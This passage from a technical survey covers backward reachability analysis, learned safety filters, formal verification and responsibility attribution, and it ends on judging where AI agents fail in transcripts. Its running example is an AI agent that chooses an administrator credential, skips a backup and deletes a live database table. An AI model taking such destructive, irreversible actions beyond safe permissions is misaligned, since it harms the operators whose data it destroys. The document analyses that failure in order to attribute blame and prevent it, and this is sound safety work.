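The system rarely controls everything that happens to it, so engineers include a disturbance d, such as wind or a wet road, and assume the worst case. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which the disturbance can respond to the controller's present choice but not to its future ones. If a wet road might reduce the car's braking to 4 metres per second every second, the car may need 50 metres to stop, and V at 45 metres falls from 5 to −5.

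The value function satisfies a min-max version of the Bellman equation, often called the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) }

The agent picks the action with the highest value under the worst disturbance. The outer minimum is the smaller of that future value and the present distance. States with a negative value form the *backward reachable set*, from which the worst disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set whatever the agent does. Researchers in formal verification compute similar sets exactly in finite models.

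### Keeping the worst moment instead of adding up costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards or costs over time, which can hide a violation. Suppose one drone's distances from a building are 5, 5, −1 and 5 metres, where the negative distance means a crash, and another drone stays 1 metre away throughout. The distances add up to 14 for the first flight and 4 for the second, so the sum ranks the crashed flight higher. The minimum is −1 for the first flight and 1 for the second, which ranks them correctly, because larger distances before or after a crash cannot raise the minimum.

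The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) makes a related criticism of the usual approach to safe training, which keeps the expected total cost below a limit. Any limit above zero permits some violations, and designers need experience with the task to choose the limit.

Totals are still the right measure for harm that accumulates, such as pollution or wear on a machine. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to such cases by adding the remaining cost budget to the state. Before each step, its method removes every action whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds the budget. In a system without randomness, the method can subtract each cost from the budget as it arises. The paper shows that this subtraction is inadequate when there is randomness, and that the budget must then be updated differently.

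### The running example under worst-case chance

A database has no natural measure of distance to a loss, so let ℓ be −1 at s3 and +1 everywhere else. If we assume the worst outcome of every chance event, every deletion hits the live table, so deleting has a value of −1. The skipped backup and the administrator credential each have a value of +1, because the agent can still preview the command.

| Choice | Risk under the usual policy | Lowest achievable risk | Worst-case value | Lowest achievable risk, no preview available | Worst-case value, no preview available |
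|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator credential | 0.16 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Skip the backup | 0.40 | 0 | +1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Delete | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 | −1 |

The last two columns show what happens if the agent can't preview commands. Skipping the backup then commits it to an unsafe deletion, so the first flagged choice comes one step earlier. The flag depends on which precautions exist, not on how often the agent takes them. An investigator using this method to assign blame therefore needs an accurate list of the agent's options at each step.

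Assuming the worst outcome of chance is crude for software, because deleting would still have a value of −1 if the command hit the live table only once in a million times. Averaging distances over chance doesn't work well either, because a bad outcome can be offset by one far from danger. Ganai and colleagues describe a solution that replaces the distance with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The Bellman equation then gives the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the unsafe set, which is the dead-end value with the sign reversed.

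### Discounting and its effect on the boundary

The safety Bellman equation can have more than one solution, which is awkward for a learning algorithm. In the running example, a value of −1 for every state, including the safe ends, satisfies the equation. Harm appears unavoidable from each state because it appears unavoidable from the next, so an algorithm that started from those estimates would never correct them.

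Ganai and colleagues describe the solution that Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019, which adds a discount factor γ. With the signs used here and no disturbance, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Each update now shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. The algorithm therefore reaches the same solution from any initial estimates, at least when it can store and update every state's value exactly.

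However, discounting moves the boundary of the unsafe region. Suppose that ℓ is again +1 in safe states and −1 in unsafe ones, and that γ is 0.9. A doomed state k steps before the violation has the value 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is −0.80 at one step and −0.06 at six steps, but positive at seven. An agent that is certain to fail in seven steps would therefore count as safe. If γ is raised to 0.99, the error first appears at 69 steps, but the estimates take longer to settle.

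El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove this error. They multiply each future distance by the discount and then take the minimum. A positive discount can't change the sign of a distance, so the result is negative exactly when the system must enter the unsafe set. For one time step and no disturbance, the equation becomes

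V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }

They prove that their version has a single solution, that repeated updates converge to it, and that it matches the value function from the continuous-time equation.

Learning this boundary may still be difficult. In the same setting with γ = 0.9, a doomed state seven steps before the violation has a value of −0.48, which is easy to recognise. At 43 steps, the delay in Huo and colleagues' illustration, the value is only −0.01. A state from which the system can stay safe forever has a value of 0, because discounting shrinks its distances towards zero over time. A neural network would have to distinguish −0.01 from 0 reliably, and the value no longer shows how large a safe system's margin is.

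El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two small systems: an object pushed along a line, which has two dimensions, and a car with constant speed and limited steering, which has three. For the car, the learned boundary closely matched the one from a standard solver. Both tests used a known model of the system to generate the training targets, so the results don't show how well the method learns from experience alone. They also don't show whether training a neural network this way always converges.

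### Why exact solutions don't scale

The standard way to solve the safety Bellman equation is to divide the state space into a grid and compute a value at every point. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million values and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used this approach in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has more than six dimensions even without counting the speed of each joint or the objects on the table.

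Neural networks avoid the grid by learning from sampled states. The survey lists learned versions that work with up to 112 dimensions, using laser scanner readings. The network that Chen and colleagues trained to predict a humanoid's falls also learned such a value. Most of the learned methods in the survey assume that the system is deterministic.

A grid solution guarantees safety across the whole region, up to the accuracy of the grid and the model, but a learned network gives no such guarantee. The network can give the wrong sign anywhere, and errors are most likely near the boundary, where the values are close to zero and a correct decision matters most. The learned controller may also fail to keep the system safe from states that the network rates as safe. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) measured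 these errors in an easy case. They trained a network on a simulated car's true position and heading, then checked it against a grid solution. The network wrongly rated 1.1 percent of all states as safe. Its controller also crashed from 4 of 250 starting states from which the exact controller would have avoided the obstacle.

### Robots that learn what counts as failure

For many failures nobody can write down a signed distance. A household robot shouldn't spill a bag of sweets, but no simple formula relates the position of its gripper to a spill. Nakamura and colleagues let the robot learn both the distance and the physics from camera images. Their system, the *latent safety filter*, works as follows:

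1. A *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, learns from recorded runs. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. People or a simulator label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score, which replaces the signed distance.
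3. A learning algorithm solves the discounted safety Bellman equation inside the world model, so it can practise failures without causing them.
4. In use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is too low, a backup controller takes over and steers towards safety.

A simulated task shows the difference between detecting a failure and detecting that it has become unavoidable. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a run where it pushed too hard, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. For assigning blame, the relevant action is the push that started the fall rather than anything the robot did in the next fourteen steps.

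Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, the safety critic that blocks actions above a risk threshold. In this test both assumed that later behaviour would be as safe as possible, and each system attempted the task 50 times.

| System | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
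| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 attempts each, the gap between 10 toppled stacks and 14 could easily be chance. The difference in completed attempts is more convincing. Halving SQRL's threshold nearly stopped the robot from working, while with the latent filter it was at least as safe and finished every attempt that didn't end in a failure.

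The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 deliberate spills. A controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere when a good controller lifted the bag.

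### Unfamiliar states

The same filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two stiffer kinds of M&M's bag, although it began to intervene with one of them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the part that predicts motion had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

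Gaps in a world model can make the value function rate safe states as doomed or doomed states as safe. In another test, the researchers trained the model on a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting value function rated states as doomed if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle. That error is cautious, but it would mislead an investigation by placing the point of no return too early.

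The opposite error, judging an unsafe state to be safe, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into an unsafe area that the training data never covered, and the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. The safety Bellman equation makes such mistakes worse by favouring actions whose predictions are wrongly optimistic, which is also how ordinary safety critics come to underestimate risk.

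Seo and colleagues respond by treating unreliable predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree, after removing the disagreement that comes from ordinary randomness. If the remaining disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the state counts as unsafe. The new signed distance is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The value function then steers the robot away from known failures and from situations that the model can't predict.

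In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block in place. Without a filter, it failed in 41 percent of 1,000 attempts. The original latent filter reduced this to 30 percent and the new one to 20 percent. However, the new filter overrode about 38 percent of the robot's actions, compared with 7 percent for the original, and the robot ran out of time in 8 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent. On a real robot, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had knocked over a Jenga tower, and the new filter prevented more of the collapses than the original.

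The threshold has a large effect on the results. In a test with a simulated car, the value function identified 95 percent of unsafe states at the threshold Seo and colleagues had calibrated, but only 43 percent when they raised it by 0.3. They calibrate with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the threshold from recorded runs not used in training. This limits how often the filter will flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It can't guarantee that the filter will flag unfamiliar situations, because the calibration data contain none.

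## Working backward from a bad state in formal verification

A learned estimate of danger can be wrong for any state because it comes from a limited number of runs. Formal verification instead starts from a model that lists every state of the system and every possible move between states. A computer can then work backward from the bad state and find every way of reaching it, including ways that appear in no recorded run. This proves which paths lead to the bad state in the model, but the proof may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

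### Weakest preconditions

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced a backward calculation for program code in 1975. Take a script that saves a backup to disk, where := gives the variable on the left the value on the right:

1. size := 2 × records
2. size := size + 100
3. free := free − size

The bad outcome is a negative amount of free space after line 3. To find which starting conditions lead to it, we take the condition free < 0 and move up through the script, replacing each variable with the expression that the line assigns to it:

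- before line 3, free − size < 0, which means free < size;
- before line 2, free < size + 100;
- before line 1, free < 2 × records + 100.

With 1,000 records and 2,000 units of free space, the script is already certain to fail when it starts, although the free space turns negative only at the last line. None of the three lines involves a choice, so the blame belongs to the decision to run the script with too little space.

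The last condition in the list is a *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition on the start that guarantees a given condition Q at the end. Three rules cover most simple programs:

- wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e in place of x;
- wp(A; B, Q) = wp(A, wp(B, Q)), where A; B means A followed by B;
- wp(if b then A else B, Q) = (b and wp(A, Q)) or (not b and wp(B, Q)).

Loops are harder to work backward through because the number of steps isn't fixed. Either a programmer supplies a condition that stays true on every pass, or the computer repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

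The backup script's starting values determine whether it must fail or can't fail. Inputs and random choices can leave the outcome open. Once the agent in the running example has sent the deletion command, the loss is possible but not certain. Analysts must therefore specify whether a backward analysis looks for states from which the loss can happen or states from which it must happen.

### States that may reach the harm and states that must

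One question is whether the harm is possible. The *predecessors* of a set of states X are the states with at least one move into X:

pre(X) = { s : some move from s leads into X }

The computer starts with the bad states and repeatedly adds the predecessors of the states it has, stopping when a round adds nothing new. In the running example it starts with s3, adds s2, s1 and s0 in turn, and stops after the fourth round adds nothing. This always ends in a finite model because the number of states is limited. If the starting state isn't in the final set, no run of the model can reach a bad state. Here s0 is in the set, so a loss is possible from the beginning.

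The computer can also find the states from which harm is certain by adding a state only if all of its moves lead into the set. Since s2 has moves to safe end states, the first round adds nothing and the set contains only s3.

Neither set helps much in assigning blame. All four states may reach the loss, so no step of the failed run made the loss possible. Only s3 must reach it, so the loss was not inevitable until the records were gone.

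A more useful answer comes from treating the problem as a game. One player tries to avoid the harm, an opponent tries to cause it, and each state belongs to the player who chooses the next move there. The *attractor* is the set of states from which the opponent can force the harm. The computer builds it backward from the bad states with two rules:

- add a state that belongs to the opponent if at least one move leads into the set;
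- add a state that belongs to the other player if every move leads into the set.

To apply this to the running example, we need a state d between s2 and s3, in which the agent has sent the command but the target isn't yet settled. The result depends on who makes the choices.

| Who chooses | States from which the loss follows |
|---|---|
| An opponent chooses everything | s0, s1, s2, d, s3 |
| The agent chooses its actions, an opponent picks the target | d, s3 |
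| The same, but the agent can't preview commands | s2, d, s3 |
| The agent chooses its actions and the target | s3 |

The top row is the set of states that may reach the loss, and the bottom row is the set that must. The step that enters the attractor is the deletion in the second row and skipping the backup in the third. Worst-case reachability gave the same answers, since the attractor is its counterpart for systems with discrete states instead of continuous motion.

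A computer can find an attractor by looking at each move only once if it keeps a count, for each state, of the moves that don't yet lead into the set. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) cites the result that the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of states and moves.

### The first choice that guarantees the harm

An attractor shows where the harm became unavoidable, but the step that led there may not have been anyone's choice. *Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation* (Deng and Cousot, 2019) defines an action as responsible for a behaviour in a given run if the action could have turned out differently and was the first such action to guarantee the behaviour, judged by what a particular observer knows.

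Their main example is a program that controls access to a secret file. Two administrators each enter 1 to approve or 0 to reject, and a system setting supplies a permission of 1 (read) or 2 (read and write). The program multiplies the three numbers and allows reading if the result is at least 1.

If both administrators enter 0, neither caused the refusal under the but-for test, because the other's 0 would have been enough. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, both are causes, as are two program variables that only passed on the zeros. Deng and Cousot hold only the first administrator responsible, because that administrator's 0 guaranteed the refusal before the second entered a value. If the first enters 1 and the second enters 0, the second is responsible. The system setting is never responsible, because neither of its values can force or prevent a refusal.

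The answer changes if the second administrator doesn't know what the first one entered. From her point of view, her own 0 guarantees the refusal, so she is responsible whenever she enters it. If she enters 1 and the program still refuses access, she can't hold anyone responsible, because as far as she knows the outcome was still open.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Collect all possible runs of the program. The access program has eight, six of which end in a refusal.
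2. List the behaviours of interest and order them by how much they say, from "not yet settled" to "reading fails" or "reading succeeds".
3. For each observer, work out the strongest behaviour that each unfinished run already guarantees.
4. Choose a behaviour and a run, and find the first event after which the run guarantees that behaviour.

In another example, a program looks up an account balance, asks for a withdrawal amount and subtracts it. If the balance was already zero or negative, the lookup is responsible for the negative result, and the investigation should move to earlier transactions. If it was positive, the withdrawal is responsible, and the bank can prevent the problem by limiting the amount a customer may enter. Deng and Cousot assume throughout that permissions can change but the code can't. An operator who can restrict an agent's credentials but can't rewrite the agent is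 in much the same position.

Under this definition, none of the agent's three choices in the running example is responsible for the loss, because a safe end was still possible after each of them. The command hitting the live table guaranteed the loss. Deng and Cousot count random events as free to turn out differently, so chance is responsible.

But suppose the target wasn't random, and the deletion script read it at the start of the run from a settings file that named the live table. Reading the file didn't guarantee that the table's data would be lost, because the agent could still have made a backup or previewed the command. Sending the deletion command did guarantee the loss, so it is the responsible action for an observer who knows what the file contained. For an observer who doesn't know, the outcome was still open after the agent sent the command.

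Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also make responsibility depend on knowledge, but they use the participants' knowledge. A group is responsible for an outcome if, at some state of the run, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome in every situation it couldn't rule out, and no smaller group had such a strategy. A group that could have prevented the outcome only by a lucky guess doesn't meet this condition. The agent in the running example does, because it could have chosen the narrow credential at the start without knowing anything about the database.

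### Suspects and acquittals

A program with loops or unrestricted inputs can have infinitely many runs, and no algorithm can determine responsibility for every such program. Deng and Cousot therefore use *abstract interpretation*, a technique that replaces exact sets of values with simpler descriptions, such as "between −1 and 1". Each description covers every value that can occur and perhaps some that can't.

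Their version builds a graph of the program from these descriptions and labels the end points as bad or good. It then works backward, labelling a point "bad" if everything after it is bad and "either" if both kinds of ending lie ahead. A separate analysis must confirm that the program can reach those endings, and if the analysis can't confirm this, the label is "unknown". Finally, the method follows each path forward to the first step that arrives at "bad". If that step comes from a point labelled "either", its action is *definitely responsible*. If it comes from "unknown", the action is only *potentially responsible*, and so is every earlier action on the path that involved a choice.

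Deng and Cousot prove that this method is *sound*, meaning that every action it labels definitely responsible is responsible, and that it labels every responsible action at least potentially responsible. Imprecision can still make it label as potentially responsible some actions that are not responsible.

One example shows why earlier actions must remain candidates for blame. A program reads a, which may be 1, 0 or −1, then reads b, which may be 1 or −1, and multiplies them. The bug occurs when the product is 0, which only a can cause. An analysis that describes b as "between −1 and 1" can't exclude b = 0, so it wrongly treats b as a possible cause. If it stopped there, it would miss a.

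A very imprecise analysis would mark every choice in the program as possibly responsible, which is sound but useless. Deng and Cousot worked out the method on small examples and didn't provide an implementation, so it is unknown how often this would happen in practice.

### Replaying a failed run with some choices free

Naming a single responsible action hides the fact that several different changes could have prevented the harm. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025, extended in 2026), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, divide responsibility among all the states where a different choice would have mattered. Their method works as follows:

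1. Take the model and the failed run. At every state of the run, remove all moves except the one that the run took.
2. Pick a set of states and give them back their other moves.
3. Check whether those states can now avoid the violation. This is a game like the one above.
4. Repeat this for every set, and use the results to calculate each state's Shapley value.

If C is a set of states, let v(C) be 1 if freeing C makes the violation avoidable and 0 if it doesn't. With n states in total, the responsibility of state s is

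R(s) = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every set C that doesn't contain s. This is the same as freeing the states one at a time in every possible order, and counting how often s is the one that makes the difference.

In the running example, freeing s0, s1 or s2 alone is enough to make the violation avoidable. Whichever of them comes first in an order has that effect, and each comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Freeing s3 changes nothing, so its value is 0. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, each of the first three choices has a responsibility of 1, whereas Shapley values always add up to 1 if the violation was avoidable.

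Baier, Klatt and colleagues prefer Shapley values because Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the size of the smallest set of other changes that would make a state decisive. Under that measure, a state that is decisive in one combination of three would outrank a state that is decisive in hundreds of combinations of four.

The method also leaves out how likely each move is. Skipping the backup raised the risk three times as much as choosing the administrator credential did, but both get a 1/3 share of the blame because the model includes only which moves are possible.

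### Optimistic and pessimistic versions

A freed state may lead to states that the failed run never visited, and the result depends on what happens there. The *optimistic* version assumes that those states help avoid the violation, while the *pessimistic* version assumes that they help cause it unless they are in the freed set.

The running example gives the same result either way, because every alternative leads straight to a safe end. To see a difference, suppose that a backup prevents the loss only if the agent then tests it. Making a backup would then lead to a new state, b, where the agent either tests the backup or doesn't.

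| State | Optimistic responsibility | Pessimistic responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| s0: picks the credential | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| s1: skips the backup | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| s2: deletes without a preview | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| b: would have tested the backup | 0 | 1/12 |

In the pessimistic version, making a backup helps only if the agent can also be relied on to test it, so s1 and b have to change together. The other two choices prevent the loss on their own and are assigned most of the responsibility. State b is assigned a share even though the failed run never reached it, which is odd for an explanation of that run but useful to someone looking for repairs.

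The pessimistic version is also much harder to compute. The table below covers four kinds of requirement. In it, #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

| Requirement | Optimistic: is a state responsible at all? | Optimistic: its exact share | Pessimistic: is a state responsible at all? | Pessimistic: its exact share |
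|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never reach a bad state | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Reachability: eventually reach a good state | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Büchi: reach a good state again and again | polynomial time | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity: a more general class | in NP | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

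The optimistic version is easy for safety and reachability because a responsible state can always prevent the failure alone. All responsible states therefore get equal shares, and the method only separates states that could have helped from those that couldn't. This does not hold for a Büchi requirement, such as a server that must keep answering requests, because two states may have to change together to create a loop that keeps returning to a good state.

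### Large models

Checking every set of states is practical for only about 30 states, since each extra state doubles the number of sets. Baier, Klatt and colleagues reduce the work with a *refinement algorithm*. It starts with all the states in one block, or a few, and frees or fixes each block as a whole. If a block makes a difference, the algorithm splits it and tries again. It stops when every block that makes a difference contains only one state. They prove that these states are exactly the ones with some responsibility. The algorithm can leave a million irrelevant states together in one block without checking them individually.

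To decide where to split a block, the algorithm looks for states at the *frontier*, the edge of the region that becomes winnable when the block is free. For safety and reachability, at least one frontier state always has some responsibility. When the researchers split blocks at random instead, the program ran out of time on every model they tried.

In tests, the algorithm ran on a laptop with a 60-second time limit. In the table, a "part" is a state or a group of states that a quick first check couldn't rule out.

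| Model | Parts | Responsible parts | Checking every set | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals coordinating an attack | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Railway station | 27 | 24 | 25.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Philosophers sharing forks | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Medical laboratory | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23.1 s |
| Artificial model with a million states | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.7 s |

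Refinement helps most when few parts are responsible. In the philosophers model every part is responsible, so refinement only adds time. Two models built as stress tests had large frontiers in which half the states had no responsibility. For each model, only one of the four frontier rules found a solution within the limit, and that rule was different for the two models.

The medical laboratory is the most realistic test. Ten centrifuges check samples by how fast they soak into a test strip. An infected sample moves 2 or 3 centimetres a minute and a clean one moves at most 1 centimetre, so a sample that has moved 4 centimetres or more after three minutes counts as infected. A model checker, a program that searches a model for violations, found that the laboratory could report more clean samples than it had received. The model has 1.7 million states and hundreds of lines of code, so it is too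 large to inspect by hand.

Grouping the states by component and then applying refinement gave a responsibility of 1/2 to centrifuge 5 and 1/2 to the scheduler. The code for centrifuge 5 used "less than or equal to" instead of "equal to" when checking whether three minutes had passed, so the centrifuge could stop early and report an infected sample as clean. The scheduler shares the responsibility because it could have avoided sending samples to that centrifuge. This was a single fault in one of ten otherwise identical components, which is probably about the easiest kind to find this way.

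### From states to components

A developer usually wants to know which component to repair, and a list of individual states doesn't show this directly. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann therefore assign responsibility to *actors*, groups of states that the method frees or fixes together. They form the groups in three ways:

- By module. Several modules may be able to move in the same state, so the method adds a scheduler that picks which one moves next. Each state then belongs to the scheduler, a module or an action that several modules perform jointly.
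- By the value of a variable. In one example, a tired passenger groups the states of a twelve-hour drive by the time of day to find out when she must be awake to give directions. The answer is at 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock.
- By action. The method splits each state into smaller ones that ask, for each action in turn, whether to allow it.

The time needed grows exponentially with the number of actors but only linearly with the number of states. With seven actors, the program could handle models with 500,000 states.

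Their tests use the pessimistic version, which can assign blame to someone who did nothing. In one story, Rebeca fits a window with ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks it with a rock. Julia could also have thrown a rock but doesn't. Rebeca gets 2/3 of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia get 1/6 each. Rebeca could have saved the window on her own, but if Ada had held back, Julia might have thrown a rock instead.

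A more practical test used a protocol that sends a message in pieces over an unreliable channel. In the failed run, the first piece kept getting lost until the sender gave up. Grouping states by what the sender was doing put two-thirds of the responsibility on the time it spent waiting for a reply, which was puzzling because the sender makes no choices while it waits. This result was misleading on its own, but it showed where to look next. When the researchers also grouped states by what the channel was doing, the responsibility fell on the moments when the channel begins to transmit, which is when it can drop a piece.

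Results can also change when a developer describes the same system differently. In one model of three generals, choosing a message and sending it were a single step, and the scheduler got all the responsibility. When the researchers split them into two steps, the scheduler's share dropped to 8 percent and the modules got the other 92 percent.

The running example is sensitive in the same way. If the model includes the separate state d for the command's unsettled target, freeing d also prevents the loss, since the command could then hit the old records. Each of the agent's choices then has a 1/4 share of the responsibility instead of 1/3, and the rest goes to chance. Marking d as part of the environment, which the method allows, returns each share to 1/3. Someone therefore has to decide, before the calculation starts, which parts of the system can bear responsibility.

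### Controllers that are neural networks

The models so far have separate states and known rules for moving between them. Backward analysis is harder when a neural network steers a physical system, because the analysis must find which inputs could have produced a given output. Many inputs can produce the same output, and they may form many separate regions. Forward analysis instead starts from the possible initial states and calculates where the system can go. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande and Katz, 2026) attributes the dominance of forward analysis to the poor scaling of backward methods.

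Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine both directions. They describe the system by

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) × δ

where x is the present state, F describes the physics, u is the network's output, ε is a disturbance such as wind and δ is the length of a time step. Because of the disturbance, each state has a whole set of possible results. A state *may* reach a region if at least one of those results lies in it, and *must* reach it if all of them do.

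To prove that the system avoids its unsafe states, the analysis computes the set of states that may reach them and checks that this set contains no initial state. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the analysis computes the set of states that must reach the goal and checks that this set contains every initial state.

Exact sets usually take too much computation, so verifiers use approximations that err toward caution. They can overestimate the set of states that may reach danger, which at worst causes a false alarm, and underestimate the set that must reach the goal. Akinwande and colleagues give one algorithm that overestimates sets and three that underestimate them, each balancing speed and precision differently. On their benchmarks, these clearly outperformed earlier backward methods, and adding backward analysis to forward analysis improved verification overall.

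The network's behaviour is fixed in this analysis, so a state that must reach the unsafe set is one from which this particular network will fail, though another controller might still escape. If reachability analysis under the best possible control shows that escape was possible, an investigator should blame the network's actions from that state onward as well as the steps that led there.

### The model and its size

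Every proof in this section depends on the model being accurate. In the PocketOS case, if an engineer had assumed that the 48-hour delay on Railway's web dashboard also applied to its API, their model would have had no transition from a deletion to an immediate loss, and a backward analysis would have proved such deletions harmless.

The number of states is the other obstacle. A system with 30 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a backup exists or a file is locked, has about a billion states. A language model's state includes the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. That is too many states to list or work backward through.

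One way around this is to leave out the language model and assume that the agent may take any action its permissions allow. The analysis then covers only the environment, which is often small enough to describe. In the running example, the loss is reachable from s0 while the administrator credential is available. If the operator removes that credential, the only remaining move from s0 leads to a safe end, so nothing the agent does can cause the loss. Removing it also blocks the 84 percent of administrator runs that would have ended safely.

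## Finding the decisive step by reading an agent's transcript

An analysis that leaves out the language model shows what an agent could do with its permissions, but not which of its decisions led to a particular failure. To find that decision, an investigator often has only the transcript of a single run. The states in that run will probably never occur again, so the investigator can't average over runs, and there is no model to work backward through. Reading the transcript can still work because the reader, whether a person or a language model, already knows how such tasks usually go. For example, a database engineer can see from one transcript that deleting records without a backup was risky.

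Huo and colleagues describe several studies that catalogued how agents fail. One found recurring failures in 120 runs, such as repeating the same action or ignoring a tool's output. Another identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents. A third, covering 10,000 runs, found that a badly specified plan does more damage than no plan. These catalogues help developers decide what to monitor, but they don't locate the mistake in a given run.

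### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search into a measurable task. They take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keeping everything before it the same and letting the later actions change in response. If the run then succeeds, the mistake is a *decisive error*. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest marks the decisive step.

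In the running example, correcting any one of the agent's three choices would have led to a safe outcome, so the decisive step is the earliest one, the choice of the administrator credential. Given how the agent usually behaves, this choice raised the risk less than the other two did. The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. An investigator who considers the administrator credential acceptable would name the skipped backup instead.

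The definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even a harmless one, because the procedure also repairs the later mistakes that caused the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the system continue on its own from the corrected step.

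The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and the remaining runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The benchmark has two main measures. *Agent accuracy* is the share of runs in which a method names the responsible agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the exact step. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a language model as a judge:

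- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- Binary search: the model picks the half of the transcript that contains the mistake, then repeats this until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the responsible agent, but only 14.2 percent for identifying the decisive step. In the hand-designed team's runs, no method found more than 8.8 percent of the decisive steps. Jin and colleagues later measured the accuracy of random guessing at about 16 percent for the algorithm-built teams and 6 percent for the hand-designed one, so the judges did little better than chance at finding the decisive step.

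### Stronger models as judges

More recent models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the algorithm-built teams' runs, which average 9 steps, and on the hand-designed team's, which average 29. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4 percent of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 percent of the longer ones. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the older GPT-4o used the three original strategies and found it in at most 22 percent of the shorter runs and 14 percent of the longer ones.

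Finding the responsible agent remains easier than finding the decisive step. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82 percent of the longer runs but the right step in only 36 percent. Each agent takes many actions, so a judge can identify the right agent but choose the wrong step.

One reason judges choose the wrong step is that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The click looks ordinary, so a judge that scores each step separately will tend to blame one of the failed attempts to recover, which look like obvious errors.

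### Following dependencies between steps

A judge is less likely to make this error if it first works out which steps relied on which. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this as follows:

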